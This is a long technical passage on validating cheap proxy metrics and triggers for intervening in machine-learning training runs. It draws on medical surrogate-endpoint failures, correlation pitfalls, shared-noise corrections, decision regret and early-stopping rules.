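The best-known failure of a surrogate is the use of heartbeat regularity to judge heart drugs. People who have had a heart attack often develop extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These arrhythmias are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death, so doctors expected that suppressing them would save lives. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed them effectively, and US regulators approved the drugs for severe cases without a trial that measured deaths. Fleming and DeMets report that more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

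The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the drugs on heart-attack survivors. Each patient first took a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats, and only those in whom it did were randomly assigned. Judged by the surrogate, the treatment therefore worked for everyone in the comparison.

The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early, when 33 patients on the drugs had died suddenly compared with 9 on placebo. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). The death rate on the drugs was 2.4 times the rate on placebo, somewhat less than the tripling that Fleming and Powers mention. Arrhythmia caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. Later results showed that moricizine also increased the risk of death.

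### How a better surrogate can accompany a worse outcome

A treatment can improve a surrogate, and a better surrogate can be associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment can make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Fleming and DeMets distinguish four causal arrangements in which relying on a surrogate leads to the wrong conclusion. All four have counterparts in the repair company's run, where answer length is the surrogate for the raters' scores.

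- The surrogate is not on the causal path to the outcome. Perhaps the reward model favours answers that look thorough, which makes them both longer and vaguer. Shortening the answers would then leave them just as vague.
- Several paths lead to the outcome, and the treatment affects only the one that runs through the surrogate. If the answers are padded and also wrong about wiring, an intervention that removes the padding leaves the wiring errors.
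- The treatment works along a path that bypasses the surrogate. In chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, the drug interferon-γ cut serious infections by 70% with no detectable effect on a laboratory measure of how well cells killed bacteria. Better training data might likewise correct the chatbot's mistakes without changing the length of its answers, and the company would wrongly conclude that the data had not helped.
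- The treatment has effects of its own that have nothing to do with the disease. A penalty on length might teach the model to leave out safety warnings.

Fleming and DeMets consider unintended effects the most important of these, and such effects are the most likely explanation for the arrhythmia trial's result, although nobody knew the mechanism when the trial ended. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022) explains that if a side effect is constant, a bigger improvement in the surrogate still means a better outcome. But if the harm grows in proportion to the benefit that comes through the surrogate, improving the surrogate may not improve the outcome at all.

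The statistician Tyler VanderWeele, who analysed the paradox in 2013, also described a cause that is hidden by averages. The treatment may improve the surrogate in some patients, while the outcome depends on the surrogate in others. Suppose half of the chatbot's questions are easy and half are hard, and raters dislike long answers only on the hard ones. An intervention cuts the easy answers from 300 words to 100 and lengthens the hard ones from 300 to 400. Average length falls from 300 to 250, which looks like progress, but the answers to hard questions, the only ones whose length matters to raters, have become worse.

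### Four levels of evidence for a trigger

In training, the intervention corresponds to the treatment, the proxy metric to the surrogate endpoint, and the target signal to the true endpoint. A run corresponds to a patient, and an experiment that compares runs with and without an intervention corresponds to a trial. Prentice's main criterion requires that, at a given answer length, the raters' scores be the same whether or not the company has intervened.

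Developers have one great advantage over doctors. They can copy a checkpoint, intervene in one copy and leave the other alone, so they can observe what would have happened to the same "patient" without treatment. The evidence they can collect falls into four levels:

| Level | What the developer has observed | What it justifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proxy and target agree across the checkpoints of one run | Using the proxy to decide when to pay for a target measurement | Whether they agree in other runs, or merely both change with time |
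| 2 | They agree across separate runs | Abandoning runs that will probably fail, or starting an intervention that other evidence supports | Whether changing the proxy changes the target |
| 3 | Interventions that move the proxy move the target by a predictable amount | Comparing interventions of the tested kinds by the proxy, and deciding when to end them | Other kinds of intervention, and whether the whole rule pays |
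| 4 | Runs under the trigger end with better target scores than runs on a fixed schedule | Letting the rule act automatically in similar runs | Larger models, other tasks, and why the rule works |

The first two levels correspond roughly to individual-level association, and level 3 to trial-level association. Level 2 is stronger than level 1 because it covers more than one run, but a third factor may still explain the association. If the runs with long answers also had high learning rates, the learning rate may have caused both the length and the bad scores, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't rule that out.

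Evidence from the lower levels can still help a developer choose which proxies deserve an expensive test. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) examined 69 candidate proxies for a slow business metric, using 262 past experiments at the online retailer Zalando. Each experiment had shown a change to a random group of customers. The paper compared two rankings of the candidates. One mainly reflected how closely each candidate correlated with the slow metric across customers, and the other how well their responses to the experiments agreed. The Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.65. Other researchers had expected the opposite, with clicks as the standard example. Customers who click more also buy more, but a misleading headline raises clicks and lowers purchases. The result comes from one company, and because a few experiments dominated the data, for the typical candidate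 the 262 experiments carried about as much information as ten. The result supports using correlation to shortlist proxies, which is a much weaker use than using it to decide what happens to a training run.

Level 3 requires several kinds of intervention, just as validation in medicine requires several trials. A developer who has only tested rollbacks knows how length and scores move together after one, but has no particular reason to expect the same after a change of data. Fleming and Powers give a medical example of this mistake. Lipid levels were an accepted surrogate for statins, and researchers also relied on them for torcetrapib, a drug of a different class. Torcetrapib improved lipid levels but increased deaths, possibly by raising blood pressure.

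Even a perfect proxy doesn't guarantee level 4. Dasari's retraining triggers used the model's actual errors, but they still performed worse than retraining on a schedule after both abrupt and gradual changes. A rule can fail because of its threshold, its timing or its choice of intervention, and only a test of the whole rule covers all three.

Few developers will have level 4 evidence when they first want to use a trigger. Medical regulators face the same situation and sometimes approve a drug provisionally. The US Food and Drug Administration approved flosequinan for some heart-failure patients because it improved their exercise tolerance, on condition that a trial measure its effect on deaths. The trial found 43% higher mortality, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug, according to Fleming and DeMets. A developer could likewise use a trigger provisionally, provided that it pays for the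 target measurements that could show the trigger to be harmful.

### A randomised comparison across seeds

The repair company could reach level 4 with an experiment like this. It sets its answer-length rule in advance and does a few pilot runs, in which the rule fires about twice per run, typically near steps 400 and 620. For each of several seeds, the company then trains one run that follows the trigger and another that rolls back by a set distance and halves its learning rate at steps 400 and 620, regardless of answer length.

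The schedule needs to include about as many rollbacks as the trigger produces. If it included none, better results with the trigger might only mean that rollbacks and lower learning rates help this model, in which case the company could drop the metric. A third group with no interventions would show whether either method helps at all.

At the end, raters score 500 answers from each run without knowing which method produced them. The company compares all the trigger runs, including those in which the trigger never fired, with all the scheduled runs. Leaving those out would mean comparing unusually troubled runs with ordinary ones. The answers should also come from prompts that the trigger did not use. When Provenzano made decisions and measured their payoff on the same customers, the apparent payoff of a standard method for choosing proxies rose from 0.249 to 0.562, because the same chance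 fluctuations influenced the decisions and inflated their measured payoff.

Suppose final scores differ between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point advantage at the 5% significance level. If the two groups use unrelated seeds, it needs about 29 runs in each, and the final ratings cost $58,000. Using the same seeds in both groups reduces the number of runs needed, because the two runs in each pair are identical until the first intervention. The company also has to train that shared stretch only once. If the scores within pairs correlate at 0.6, about 14 pairs are enough, and the ratings cost $28,000.

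This is practical for a 50-hour run that the company repeats every week. A laboratory that trains one very large model a year can't repeat the run 28 times. It can test the rule on smaller models, but it has to assume that the rule's advantage carries over to the large one, because level 4 evidence from the smaller models doesn't establish that.

### Starting an intervention and ending it

A trigger often determines both when to intervene and when to stop. Developers tend to use the same metric for both, although deciding to stop requires much stronger evidence. In the arrhythmia trial, for example, extra heartbeats were a good reason to worry about a patient, but their disappearance under the drug didn't show that the patient was out of danger.

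A proxy that triggers an intervention only has to predict trouble. Fleming and Powers note that a measurement can similarly be useful for diagnosis if it merely correlates with the outcome. The developer also needs evidence that the intervention helps the runs the proxy picks out, since in medicine the patients with a poor outlook are not always the ones who benefit from a given treatment. That evidence can come from measuring the target, rather than the proxy, in a few earlier experiments.

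A developer who ends an intervention because the proxy looks normal again is assuming that the proxy still tracks the target after the intervention. But the intervention may have changed only the proxy.

Suppose that in the repair company's earlier runs, without any intervention, answers of 220 words scored 7.0 on average and every additional 10 words went with a loss of 0.15 points. The current run has reached 320 words and a score of 5.5. The company copies the checkpoint and tries three interventions, with one copy left alone as a control. After 100 more steps the control still averages 320 words and 5.5 points, and the others have changed as follows:

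| Intervention | Average length | Score expected from length | Raters' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back and halve the learning rate | 240 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Drop the questions that draw padded answers | 280 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Subtract reward for every word over 250 | 220 | 7.0 | 5.6 |

After the rollback and the change of data, length predicts the score about as well as before, so the company has some reason to use length to judge whether those interventions have worked. The penalty produced the best reading and almost no improvement. The model had learned to omit steps and warnings, which was an easier way to shorten answers than cutting the padding. At 220 words, an untreated run scores 7.0 and a penalised one 5.6, so the score depends on the treatment even at a fixed length, and Prentice's criterion fails. (The penalty also trains the model directly on the proxy, a problem to which a later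 section returns.)

The same point follows from the error rates in the cost example, where a normal reading appeared at 10% of troubled checks and 95% of healthy ones. If an intervention works half the time and leaves those rates unchanged, the probability that the run has recovered, given a normal reading, is

0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 90.5%

Under the length penalty, though, most troubled runs also produce short answers. If 90% of them now look normal instead of 10%, the probability of recovery given a normal reading falls to 51.4%. The company put the chance of recovery at 50% before it looked at the metric, so a normal reading is almost no evidence of recovery.

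Because the odds are nearly even, the company should rate 100 answers, which costs $200, before it declares the problem solved. It could also remove the penalty in a copy of the run and see whether the answers grow long again. If they do, the problem remains. If they stay short, the company still won't know whether the missing steps and warnings have come back.

Strictly speaking, the weaker standard for starting an intervention applies only to the first alarm in a run. After that, the intervention has already been applied to the model, and the old error rates may no longer hold for new alarms. In the penalised run, the rule would catch 10% of troubled checks instead of 90%. The company would see a long stretch without alarms, as it would after a successful intervention, and could tell the two cases apart only from ratings that don't depend on the alarm.

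## How is it tested whether two quantities move together?

Each of the four levels of evidence depends on *co-movement*, how closely changes in the proxy metric go with changes in the target signal. Developers usually check it by plotting both quantities across a run's checkpoints and calculating their correlation. That correlation can be very high even when the two quantities are unrelated.

### Series that share a trend

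Suppose two series each rise by 1 at every checkpoint, and each has its own independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over 20 checkpoints, the steady rise contributes 35 to each series' variance and the noise contributes 1, so the correlation between the series is about 35 ÷ 36, or 0.97. Yet when one series jumps above its trend, the other is no more likely to do so. The step number would correlate even more strongly with either series (0.99), although it can't be used to detect trouble.

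Most quantities in a training run trend up or down, so nearly any two of them will correlate strongly over one run. For example, the loss falls while the KL divergence grows and the answers get longer.

*Differencing* replaces each reading with its change since the previous checkpoint. In the example, the steady rise becomes a constant, which does not affect the correlation, and the true correlation between the two sets of changes is zero. With only 19 changes, chance alone gives the estimated correlation a standard deviation of about 0.28, so a value between −0.55 and 0.55 is little evidence that the two quantities move together.

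*Detrending* fits a line or curve to each series and correlates what is left, which works only if the curve has the right shape. If two scores rise quickly and then level off, a straight line leaves the same hump in both, and the humps correlate. Other series wander without a trend because each value is the previous value plus a random step. The statistician Udny Yule described "nonsense-correlations" between such series in 1926. The correlation between two long, unrelated series of this kind is zero on average, but its standard deviation is about 0.5. Differencing solves this problem, but fitting a line does not.

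However, differencing magnifies measurement noise. If scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 2, the repair company's average over 500 answers has a standard error of 0.09, and the change between two such averages has a standard error of 0.13. A real decline of 0.1 points per checkpoint would be hard to see. The company could instead compare checkpoints 200 steps apart, which would make the decline four times as large without adding noise.

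### Lags and lead time

A trigger is most useful if the proxy moves first. Suppose the company pays raters to score nine checkpoints of a finished run:

| Step | 300 | 350 | 400 | 450 | 500 | 550 | 600 | 650 | 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 220 | 222 | 225 | 245 | 263 | 267 | 268 | 284 | 289 |
| Raters' score | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

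The two rows correlate at −0.96, but this doesn't measure timing. Changes in length and changes in score over the same 50 steps correlate at only 0.06. A *lagged correlation* shifts one series in time before comparing them. If the company pairs each change in length with the change in score over the next 50 steps, the correlation is −0.91. If it delays the score by another 50 steps, the correlation is −0.12. In this run, scores fell about 50 steps after answers grew longer.

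The −0.91 comes from seven pairs, and the company chose it as the best of three. Testing ten lags on unrelated series gives roughly a 40% chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level. The company should pick the lag on some runs and test it on others.

Smoothing can also create a lead that doesn't exist. An average over the last five checkpoints trails a steady trend by two checkpoints. If the company smooths the raters' scores this way but not answer length, length will appear to lead by 100 steps more than it does.

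A lagged correlation estimates the usual delay between two changes, while lead time depends on the whole trigger rule, including its threshold. The company can estimate lead time by replaying the rule on runs in which nobody intervened, because an intervention may prevent the harm. For each run, it records when the rule would have fired and when the score first fell below an acceptable level. If the rule would have fired at step 620, and the score was acceptable at step 650 but not at step 700, the lead time was between 30 and 80 steps. Lead time is negative when the alarm comes after the harm. The results should include these runs and those in which the harm came without an alarm, because leaving them out makes the warning look earlier and more reliable than it is.

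### Runs as observations

*Within-run correlation* is how closely the proxy and target move together across the checkpoints of one run, and *between-run correlation* is how closely they move together across separate runs. A developer needs the first to choose which checkpoint to return to, and the second to choose which of several runs to abandon. Between-run correlation uses one point per run, preferably taken at the same step in each.

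For a claim about runs, the number of observations, n, is the number of runs. The usual way to get a confidence interval for a correlation r is to convert r to z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(n − 3), compute the interval for z, and convert its ends back. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.9, the 95% interval is roughly 0.62 to 0.98. If the company counted all 20 checkpoints of each run, it would have 200 points and an interval of 0.87 to 0.92. That interval is too narrow because checkpoints from the same run are not independent. They share a seed, a data order and a learning rate, and each one starts from the parameters of the one before.

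To test whether two quantities generally move together within runs, the company would also count each run as one data point. It would calculate one correlation within each of the ten runs, preferably from changes in the two quantities. If nine of the correlations are near −0.8 and one is 0.4, it should find out what was different about that run before trusting the average.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shows that which autoencoder scores best can depend on the random seed used in training. Sparse autoencoders break a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Nobody knows the model's true features, so researchers compare autoencoders by proxy metrics. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each, saved ten checkpoints per run and scored them on 34 metrics. The choice of variant explained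 enough of the variation to be confidently distinguished from chance on only seven metrics. On several others, each of the three seeds gave a different winner among the four variants. On those metrics, a researcher who trained each variant once would have reported a winner that another seed would probably change.

The measured agreement also depends on how different the models are. The metrics' rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.44 across four autoencoders that Chanin deliberately made very different, but 0.08 across the four similar variants. A proxy that distinguishes a good run from a very bad one may therefore be useless for choosing between two good ones. A company whose runs normally differ only slightly should test its proxy on runs that are just as similar.

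Trends are poor evidence for a metric, but they can still be evidence against it. Two metrics in the audit fell at one setting as training continued, so an untrained autoencoder scored higher on them than a trained one. One of them also correlated negatively with true quality on synthetic data, where Chanin knew the correct features.

### The polygon-packing study

*Geometry-Aware Reinforcement Learning for 2D Irregular Nesting* (Lehuger and Henon-Just, 2026) tested one proxy within runs, across runs and as a training reward. The paper's policy fits a few irregular shapes, such as the outlines of circuit boards, into the smallest possible rectangle. The measure of success is occupancy, the total area of the shapes divided by the area of the rectangle. The policy starts from a complete layout and moves one shape at a time, for 80 moves per episode.

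In use, the policy gets a million episodes to search for a good layout, and only the best layout matters. This search takes about ten hours on eight graphics processors for the 15 test problems with four shapes each, which is too much computation to repeat at every checkpoint. Lehuger and Henon-Just therefore looked at the best occupancy within a single training episode. This needs no extra computation, because the training software already records occupancy after every move.

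In three of the runs, each move earned a reward equal to the change in occupancy. One of these used the default settings. Another left out 20 preliminary moves that normally precede learning in each episode, and another used a simpler method of placing shapes. A separate run received a reward only when a layout beat the best one so far in the episode, which amounts to training on the proxy. The correlations between the one-episode score and the million-episode result were as follows:

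| Checkpoints compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Default run | 0.99 |
| Run without preliminary moves | 0.99 |
| Run with simpler placement | 0.91 |
| The three runs above, pooled | 0.83 |
| Run trained on the one-episode best | −0.33 |

Within each of the first three runs, the free score ranked the checkpoints almost perfectly. When the runs were pooled, a higher one-episode score no longer reliably identified the better model, even though the pooled figure was 0.83, because the same score could go with different final results in different runs. The pooled figure also mixes agreement within runs with agreement between them. A correlation between runs alone would have only three points, and its interval couldn't be computed because the formula would divide by √0.

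The reward for new bests lowered the final occupancy from 81.18% to 80.63%, the largest loss from any change Lehuger and Henon-Just tried, even though it looked closer to the real goal than the reward for every change in occupancy. A later section explains why optimisation can reverse a correlation. In that run, they stopped using the proxy to choose a checkpoint and instead put several checkpoints through the full search.

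The 0.99 needs some caution because it compares the levels of the two scores, and both tend to rise as a policy learns. A developer who took the last checkpoint might have done as well, and the correlation can't rule that out. The −0.33 also comes from a single training run. If it was computed from ten checkpoints, for instance, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.79 to 0.38. The data are therefore good evidence that the near-perfect agreement disappeared, but much weaker evidence that it reversed.

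### When proxy and target share their noise

Independent noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If two quantities correlate at 0.9, but noise makes up 20% of the variance in one set of readings and 50% in the other, the readings will correlate at 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.57. Shared noise can make a correlation look stronger than it is, or create one where none exists.

Shared noise is common in the experiments that level 3 requires. Suppose the repair company compares copies of a checkpoint with and without an intervention, drawing 500 random questions for each copy. Hard questions get longer answers and lower scores, so length and score correlate at −0.5 across individual answers. If the treated copy draws more hard questions, the intervention will seem to lengthen answers and lower scores. Over many experiments, the estimated effects will correlate at about −0.5 even if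 none of the interventions does anything. Giving both copies the same questions removes the shared noise due to difficulty, but the length and score estimates still depend on the same sampled answers.

Provenzano, whose study of proxies at Zalando appeared in the previous section, writes this as

covariance of observed effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors

*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows why collecting more experiments doesn't remove the error. In its Netflix set-up, each experiment divides n users equally between treatment and control, and the error term is 4/n times the covariance of the two metrics across users. This term doesn't depend on the number of experiments, so a thousand small experiments give a very precise estimate that is still off by that amount.

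In the repair example, n is 1,000 answers and the variance of a score is 4, so the error variance of an estimated effect is 4 × 4 ÷ 1,000 = 0.016. If the true effects of the interventions have a standard deviation of 0.1, their variance is 0.01, and more than 60% of the variation in the company's results would be noise.

The company could remove the shared error by measuring the effect on length with one random half of the questions and the effect on score with the other half. The sampling errors then come from different answers and are independent, so their covariance is zero on average and the company doesn't need to subtract anything. Each estimate has twice the error variance it would have with all the questions, although swapping the halves and averaging the results can recover some precision. Both halves still come from the same trained copies. If the treated copy turned out worse through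 bad luck in training, both halves will show it, and only more seeds can average that out.

Bibaut and colleagues use a related method that wastes less data. They multiply each user's result by the effect estimated from everyone else in the same experiment. Leaving the user out of that estimate removes individual noise. They also describe a simpler method that estimates the error covariance and subtracts it. If a treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term metrics, and the relation is linear, the corrected figures give an unbiased forecast of a new treatment's long-term effect.

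Google researchers also remove the noise, but they take account of the fact that future decisions will still rely on noisy readings. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its *observed* effect and the *true* effect on the long-term metric:

quality = (correlation of the true effects) ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ variance of the proxy's true effects)

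A statistical model estimates the hidden quantities by separating real differences between experiments from noise within each experiment. The method was applied to 307 experiments on a recommendation system.

The formula implies that the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose proxy A has a true correlation of 0.9 with the target, but its noise variance is three times the variance of its true effects, a noise ratio of 3. Its quality is 0.9 ÷ 2 = 0.45. Proxy B has a true correlation of only 0.6 but a noise ratio of 0.2, so its quality is 0.55 and it is the better choice. With ten times as much data, A becomes the better choice, because its quality rises to 0.79 and B's only to 0.59. Likewise, a metric that a developer calculates from 20 rollouts may be a poor trigger even if it would be an excellent one with 200.

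### The dispute over removing shared error

Provenzano accepts that shared error biases the estimate but argues that removing it can make the *ranking* of proxies worse. For example, proxy A might have a true-effect covariance with the target of 1.0 and an error covariance of 1.0, while proxy B has a true-effect covariance of 0.8 and an error covariance of 0.4. A is the better proxy, and the observed covariances of 2.0 and 1.2 put it ahead by 0.8. Subtracting the exact error covariances removes the bias but reduces A's lead to 0.2.

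The subtraction doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having few experiments. If the gap has a standard error of 0.4, the uncorrected comparison picks A about 98% of the time and the corrected one only 69%. To be equally reliable, the corrected comparison needs a standard error a quarter as large, which requires 16 times as many experiments.

The example works because the better candidate also has the larger shared error. Bibaut and colleagues are concerned with the opposite case, where the worse candidate has the larger shared error, as with the misleading headlines in the previous section. Provenzano tested whether better candidates tend to have larger shared error by splitting each experiment's customers into two halves and measuring the effect on the candidate in one half and on the target in the other. The 0.65 in the previous section is the correlation between the ranking by this cleaner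 measure and the ranking by shared error. But 55 of the 69 candidates are combinations of the same 14 basic metrics. For those 14 alone, the correlation is 0.50, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.90.

In a simulation that resembled Zalando's data, ranking without correction put 82% of pairs in the right order. Two methods that subtracted the shared error scored 73% and 64%, even though they were given its exact value. A milder correction, which allows for noise in the proxy but keeps the shared error, did best at 85%. When Provenzano set the shared error to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected ranking fell to 60%, below nearly all the corrected ones. Real experiments not used in the ranking gave broadly the same order of methods, but no method differed significantly from the uncorrected ranking.

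At Zalando, only about 10% of the variation in the target's measured effects was real, whereas in the Netflix researchers' simulation, as Provenzano reconstructed it from their code, 98% or more was. The comparison of methods also left out the Google model. The finding is therefore a reasonable warning for teams ranking many proxies with a very noisy target and few experiments, but it doesn't show that corrections generally make rankings worse.

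The dispute also has limited bearing on triggers. The repair company wants to know how much the raters' score will change when an intervention shortens the answers by 10 words, and both sides agree that shared error harms estimates of the size of an effect. Since the company runs its own experiments, it can usually avoid the dispute by measuring length and score on separate questions.

### Correlation and decision regret

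A correlation measures how closely the proxy and the target agree across all the options, but a developer often acts on only one of them. *Decision regret* is the difference in target value between the best available option and the one the developer chose using the proxy.

Spearman correlation and regret can disagree badly. Suppose a proxy ranks ten checkpoints correctly except that it swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on. Its correlation is 0.94, but the company picks the second-best checkpoint. If the best is 0.8 points ahead, the regret is 0.8 points. Another proxy puts the best checkpoint first and the other nine in exactly reverse order. Its correlation is −0.45, but its regret is zero.

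In a less extreme case from Provenzano's simulation, the mild correction ordered more pairs of proxies correctly than the uncorrected ranking did, but its top five proxies were worse. Their average true correlation with the target was 0.041 below that of the best five, compared with 0.012 below for the uncorrected ranking's top five. Most of the uncorrected ranking's mistakes were in the middle of the list, where they would not affect anyone's choice.

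Wang and colleagues trained small models on 23 versions of a training dataset and compared the resulting ranking of the versions with the ranking from a larger model, whose settings they tuned separately for each version. At standard learning rates, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75 for all three kinds of small model. At much lower learning rates, it exceeded 0.92.

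If a data team tries the small model's top k datasets on the large model and keeps the best of them, its regret is how much higher the large model's loss is than with the best dataset overall. With standard learning rates and a small k, the regret could be more than 0.25. With very low learning rates, it was consistently smaller.

Their explanation starts from how a single update with learning rate η changes the validation loss:

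change ≈ −η × (g_val · g) + (η² ÷ 2) × gᵀHg

Here g is the gradient on the training data, g_val is the gradient on the validation data, and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how well the training gradient aligns with the validation gradient. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate and can reverse the ranking of two datasets. When Wang and colleagues compared a well-known web dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed their ranking.

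The evidence is unusually extensive (more than 20,000 training runs), but the largest target model had only 1 billion parameters and every run went through its data once. The evidence also concerns proxy models rather than triggers. Still, it shows that a correlation depends on the whole measuring procedure, so a developer who changes the learning rate, the prompts or the sampling of answers should test the proxy again.

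For a trigger, regret can be expressed in money. In the earlier example, 10,000 checks produced 90 true alarms, 495 false alarms and 10 misses. The correlation between alarms and real problems is 0.36, which is highly significant with so many checks. Rolling back at exactly the 100 checks with real problems would have gained $300,000, whereas rolling back at every alarm lost $27,000, so the trigger's regret is $327,000. Ignoring the alarms has a lower regret of $300,000. The company can calculate the regret of any rule by replaying it on old runs, if it knows which checks had real problems.

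### Measures of generalisation

The largest early tests of easily computed measures across training runs concerned *generalisation*, which is how well a network does on data it was not trained on. Theorists had proposed many quantities that should predict it, such as the size of the network's parameters or the sharpness of the loss, which is how steeply the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. The evidence for most of these quantities came from only a few networks.

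*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, tested more than 40 of these measures on over 10,000 image-recognition networks. They scored each measure by Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that it orders correctly minus the share that it orders wrongly. Since a setting such as the learning rate can affect both the measure and the result, they also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the scores across settings. Some measures based on sharpness did well, while several based on the size of the parameters did badly or even ordered more pairs wrongly than correctly.

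Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that an average can hide complete failures. A measure might order 95% of pairs correctly when the networks differ in depth but only 35% when they differ in learning rate. It would average 65% but mislead anyone adjusting the learning rate. They instead judged each measure by the kind of change on which it did worst, and by that standard none did better than chance.

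Later work also made sharpness look less promising. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation in more modern networks. It correlated instead with settings such as the learning rate, which could help or harm generalisation depending on the task.

A trigger needs to pass the stricter kind of test because it has to work when something is going wrong, and the developer does not know in advance what that will be. If the repair company has runs that went bad after changes to the data, learning rate and reward model, it should report the agreement between length and score separately for each type of change. The weakest agreement of the three is a better guide than an overall figure to whether the company can leave the rule unattended.

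### Fixing the threshold in advance

A team that chooses a proxy after seeing its results can nearly always find one that seems to work. With ten runs, any correlation beyond about ±0.63 is significant at the 5% level. If the team tries 20 independent metrics unrelated to the target, the chance that at least one reaches that threshold is 64%. Trying several lags, detrending methods and definitions of harm can raise that chance further.

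The remedy is to write down the metric, the lag, the unit of observation and the required result before collecting the test data. The required result should account for uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose the company requires the lower end of the 95% interval for a between-run correlation to be above 0.5. A proxy with a true correlation of 0.8 would then need about 29 runs to have an 80% chance of passing. With ten runs, the company would probably reject this proxy even though it is good.

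Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, fixed a threshold before testing whether one attempt by a coding agent could replace eight. Their proxy multiplied the share of software tests passed by two factors that penalised new bugs and heavy tool use. The target was the chance of at least one complete success in five attempts, which they estimated from eight. They required a Spearman correlation of at least 0.70 across 30 task-agent pairs but found 0.417, and concluded that single attempts are not enough. The correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.02), so without the threshold they could have presented it as support for the proxy.

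The conclusion is weaker than it looks because the agents were simulated, with random numbers in place of real attempts, and the simulation produced hardly any complete successes. If c of the eight attempts succeed, the target equals 1 − C(8 − c, 5) ÷ C(8, 5), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One success therefore gives 0.625. The target averaged 0.125 over ten tasks for one agent and zero for the other two, so two of the 30 agent-task pairs must have had one success each and the other 28 none.

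With 28 ties in the target, a proxy that gives every pair a different score cannot reach the 0.70 threshold. Even if it ranks the two successful pairs first and second, its Spearman correlation is only 0.43. Ranking them first and third would give the observed 0.417, so the proxy that Jiang and colleagues rejected had done almost as well as their data allowed. A team can avoid setting an unreachable threshold by first calculating the score a perfect ranking would get on the target data.

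## Which cheap signals are used to correct supervised training and pretraining?

The oldest triggers in machine learning come from supervised training, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Developers also use triggers in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The main ones are these:

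| Trigger | Target signal | Proxy metric | Trigger rule | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Error on future data | Error on held-out data | The error has risen by a set margin or for a set time | Stop and return to the best checkpoint |
| Early stopping without held-out data | Error on future data | Size of the gradient relative to its noise | The gradient is no larger than noise alone would make it | Stop |
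| Loss spike | Quality of the finished model | Training loss at each step | The loss is several standard deviations above normal | Skip the update or roll back |
| Attention logit | Stability of the run | Largest logit in each attention head | The logit exceeds a threshold, such as 100 | Scale down that head's weights |
| Batch size | Largest batch that still trains efficiently | Gradient noise scale | The estimate rises above the current batch size | Enlarge the batch |

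### Held-out error and Prechelt's stopping rules

A network that trains for too long on a limited set of examples starts to *overfit*. It fits accidental features of those examples, so its error on new data rises while its error on the training data keeps falling. Developers want to stop training when the error on future data is lowest, but they can only measure the error on a held-out set. If the held-out examples come from the same source as the future ones, their average error is an unbiased estimate of the error on future data. Early stopping is therefore better justified than most triggers, because the proxy and the target are the same quantity measured on different samples.

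The simplest rule is to stop as soon as the held-out error rises. Prechelt's 1998 chapter *Early Stopping* showed why this is too hasty. When he trained a small network on the Glass dataset, the held-out error had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400 (an *epoch* is one pass through the training data). The lowest was at epoch 205. However, compared with stopping shortly after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, continuing to epoch 400 took about seven times as long and improved the error by only 1.1%.

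Prechelt compared three families of early-stopping rules. E(t) is the held-out error after epoch t, and E_opt(t) is the lowest held-out error up to that epoch. The software checks the rules after every five epochs.

- GL_α stops when the *generalisation loss*, GL(t) = 100 × (E(t) ÷ E_opt(t) − 1), exceeds α.
- UP_s stops when the held-out error has risen in s successive strips.
- PQ_α stops when GL(t) ÷ P(t) exceeds α. Here P(t) = 1000 × (average training error in the strip ÷ lowest training error in the strip − 1), which is large while the training error is still falling fast.

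Suppose the lowest held-out error so far is 9.50 and the next three strips end at 9.55, 9.60 and 9.72. The generalisation loss is then 0.5, 1.1 and 2.3, so GL_1 and UP_2 fire after the second strip and GL_2 after the third. If the average training error in the third strip is 2% above the strip's lowest, P is 20 and the PQ ratio is 0.12, so PQ_0.5 lets training continue. If it is 0.4% above, the ratio is 0.58 and PQ_0.5 fires. When any of these rules stops training, the model is rolled back to the checkpoint with the lowest held-out error.

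He applied 14 such rules to each of 1,296 runs on 12 learning problems. Training time and test error in this selection are relative to GL_2:

| Rule | Training time | Test error | Share of runs in which it found the best held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP_2 | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL_2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| GL_5 | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
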